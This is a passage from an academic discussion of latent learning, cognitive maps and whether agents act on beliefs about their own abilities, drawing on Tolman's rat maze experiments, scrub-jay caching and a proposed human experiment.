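The law of effect is harder to reconcile with animals that learn something long before they have a reason to use it. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment in which hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. At each junction, one way led on and the other was a dead end. One group of rats always found food at the end of the maze, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day.

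The rats that always got food made steadily fewer wrong turns, while the third group improved only a little during the ten days without food. But once the third group found food, their errors dropped almost at once to about the level of the rats that had been fed all along. They had evidently been learning their way around without showing it, which Tolman called latent learning.

A simple model shows why this is a problem for a theory that relies only on rewarded responses. Suppose a rat stores a value for the correct turn at each junction, starting at 0. Each time it makes a correct turn, the value of that turn moves halfway towards the value of the next correct turn, or halfway towards 1 if the turn leads directly to food. On the first rewarded run, the last turn rises to 0.5 and the other 13 stay at 0. On the second run, the turn before it rises to 0.25. The effect of the food moves back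 one junction per run, so it reaches the first junction only on the fourteenth rewarded run, when the value there becomes about 0.00006. A learner that credited every recent turn would raise the first turn's value sooner, but it would also credit wrong turns.

Repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement either, because the rats without food kept running into dead ends and should have been forming a habit of it. A rat that had already learned which turns lead where would only need to learn that there was now food at the end. As in the outcome devaluation test, it would be combining two things it had learned separately.

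Response theorists could answer that the food might have brought out weak habits the rats had been forming all along. Even the rats that never found food got slightly better, perhaps because being taken out of the maze when they reached the end was a mild reward. Clark Hull, the leading response theorist of the time, came to hold that a bigger reward makes an animal act more strongly on habits it already has. The experiment therefore shows that rats can learn more than their behavior shows, but it doesn't by itself show that they had anything like a map.

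Another experiment that Tolman and Honzik published that year makes a map a more likely explanation. Rats could reach food by a short path, a medium one or a long one, and they learned to prefer them in that order. The short and medium paths joined before reaching the food. When the experimenters blocked the short path near its start, the rats backed out and usually took the medium one. When the block was on the stretch the two paths shared, most of the rats went back and took the long path, although they had not yet tried the medium one with the block in place. If running into the block had merely weakened their habit of taking the short path, they should have tried the medium one next.

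### A map or a belief

Tolman called what the rats had a "cognitive map". It resembles a belief in that it can be right or wrong, changes when the rat meets a block, and combines with new information about food. It is less clear whether rats can use it for any goal they have. In 1946 Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt let thirsty rats find water on one side of a simple maze and food on the other. When they later made the rats hungry instead, the rats kept going to the side where the water had been. A creature that believed there was food on the other side should have gone there without much difficulty. Other versions of this experiment gave results more favorable to Tolman.

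Whether to call the map a belief also depends on its format, since a map need not contain anything like a sentence. But the format matters less than the map's role in explaining which abilities the rat exercises. Unlike a trained response, the map explains why a rat turns left at a junction where it has never been rewarded for turning left.

The blocked-path experiment is also the closest this research comes to showing an ability belief. The rat's legs worked as well as ever, but it had lost the ability to reach the food by the medium path, and it behaved as though it had registered this. But a path the rat can't get through is also a path that doesn't lead to food, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the rat represented its own inability or just a fact about where the path went.

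### Abilities kept in reserve

Planning shows most clearly that people can make this distinction. Suppose the woman who makes tea is going to stay in a mountain hut that has a gas burner and a saucepan but no kettle or teapot. She has never made tea in a saucepan. Before leaving home, she packs a sieve because she thinks she will be able to boil the leaves in the saucepan and strain them. Nothing at home has ever prompted her to pack a sieve, and she has never been rewarded for packing one.

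Now suppose she doubts she can light a gas burner. She wants tea just as much, and still thinks boiling the leaves in a saucepan would make it, but she takes a flask of hot tea instead. She acts differently because her belief about what she can do has changed. One could restate her doubt, as Schwarz did for Bob and the light switch, as a doubt about what would happen if she tried to light the burner, but it would still be a belief about how her own efforts would turn out.

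When planning, people also rely on abilities they have never used in the relevant circumstances. Mandelkern knows that he could make loud, rude noises with his mouth during a colloquium talk, and asks how Vetter can explain this. Repeated success can't fully explain it, since he has never done this at a talk. Presumably he has made such noises elsewhere and sees no reason why having an audience would make him unable to. This inference extends past successes to a new case, and Mandelkern is more hopeful than Vetter that knowledge of what would happen if one tried can account for it.

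Such reasoning can go wrong when a person's past gives her poor evidence. In another paper (abstract on PhilPeople), Kikkert argues that people's social background can make it harder for them to learn what they can do. It affects what others tell them about their performance, what opportunities they see around them and whether they have ever had a try that reflected their ability. A girl whose teachers never let her near the workshop might be good with a lathe but never plan to use one. If so, the belief view explains why some abilities go unused for a lifetime.

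Some animals seem to prepare for circumstances in which they have not yet acted. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues kept western scrub-jays, birds that hide food, overnight in one of two compartments. In the morning, one compartment always had peanuts and the other had dog kibble. One evening the birds unexpectedly got both foods and a chance to hide them in either place. They tended to hide each food in the compartment where the other was provided at breakfast. Hiding food was an old habit, but they had never been rewarded for hiding those foods in those places. An expectation about breakfast seems to have guided them. Nothing suggests that they also had to consider whether they were able to hide the food.

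### How far a trained response can reach

A trained response isn't confined to the exact circumstances of training. Animals and people also respond to things that resemble what they were trained with, which psychologists call generalisation. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed that generalisation falls off roughly exponentially as things become less alike. In a simple version:

Strength in the new situation = trained strength × e^(−d)

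Here d measures how different the new situation seems to the learner. A trained strength of 0.875 falls to about 0.32 when d is 1 and to about 0.04 when d is 3. A habit of making tea with one kettle will easily extend to a similar kettle in a friend's kitchen, but not much further.

Trained responses carry over to new situations much more readily when the training was varied. In later work with the mobile, Rovee-Collier and colleagues found that three-month-olds who had trained with one mobile hardly kicked more than usual the next day under a mobile made of different objects. Babies who had trained with a different mobile each day did kick under another new one. An adult has practised most of what she does in hundreds of slightly different settings, so her trained responses may carry over to many new situations.

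Habits still have to extend to new situations through similarity. A saucepan of boiling water is somewhat like a kettle, so an extended habit might help the woman make tea once she is in the hut, but it doesn't explain why she packs the sieve. A habit theorist could appeal to a general habit of packing what she will need, formed over many journeys, but the things she will need don't all look alike, and she has to work out that a sieve is one of them. If a disposition did lead her to pack the right thing for any goal and any destination, Stalnaker would count it as a set of beliefs, and the habit theorist would have little reason to object.

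To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to make resemblance and belief favour different actions before anyone has practised the one that belief favours. Suppose people learn to open a box by turning a slow crank. The box also has a stiff-looking grip that opens it at once, and anyone can squeeze it hard enough, but nobody gets to try. After a sham strength test, the experimenters tell one group that they are strong enough to work the grip and a second group that they aren't. They tell a third group that they are strong enough but that the grip opens only an empty drawer, and they tell a fourth group only that the grip opens the box. Then everyone gets a new box that looks much like the old one, with a prize for opening it quickly.

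If people extend a trained response, all four groups should turn the crank about equally often. If they act on beliefs about their abilities, those who think they are strong enough to open the box should squeeze, and those who think they are too weak should not. The group that heard about the empty drawer would show the effect of a belief about the outcome alone. The people who heard nothing about their strength would be the most informative, because they might squeeze as often as those who had heard they were strong enough. Unless they had assumed they were strong enough, that would suggest that people don't need to believe they have an ability in order to use it, but that disbelief stops them from using it.

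The experimenters would not tell anyone which device to use, so participants would have to draw a conclusion from what they had heard. A reward theorist could object that people have been rewarded all their lives for doing what experimenters suggest, but a habit of obedience would not be enough to explain their choice. Repeating the experiment while people count backwards in threes would show whether they fall back on the crank when they have less spare attention. In either version, only each person's first choice could count, since anyone in the second group who squeezed the grip out of curiosity would find that it opened.
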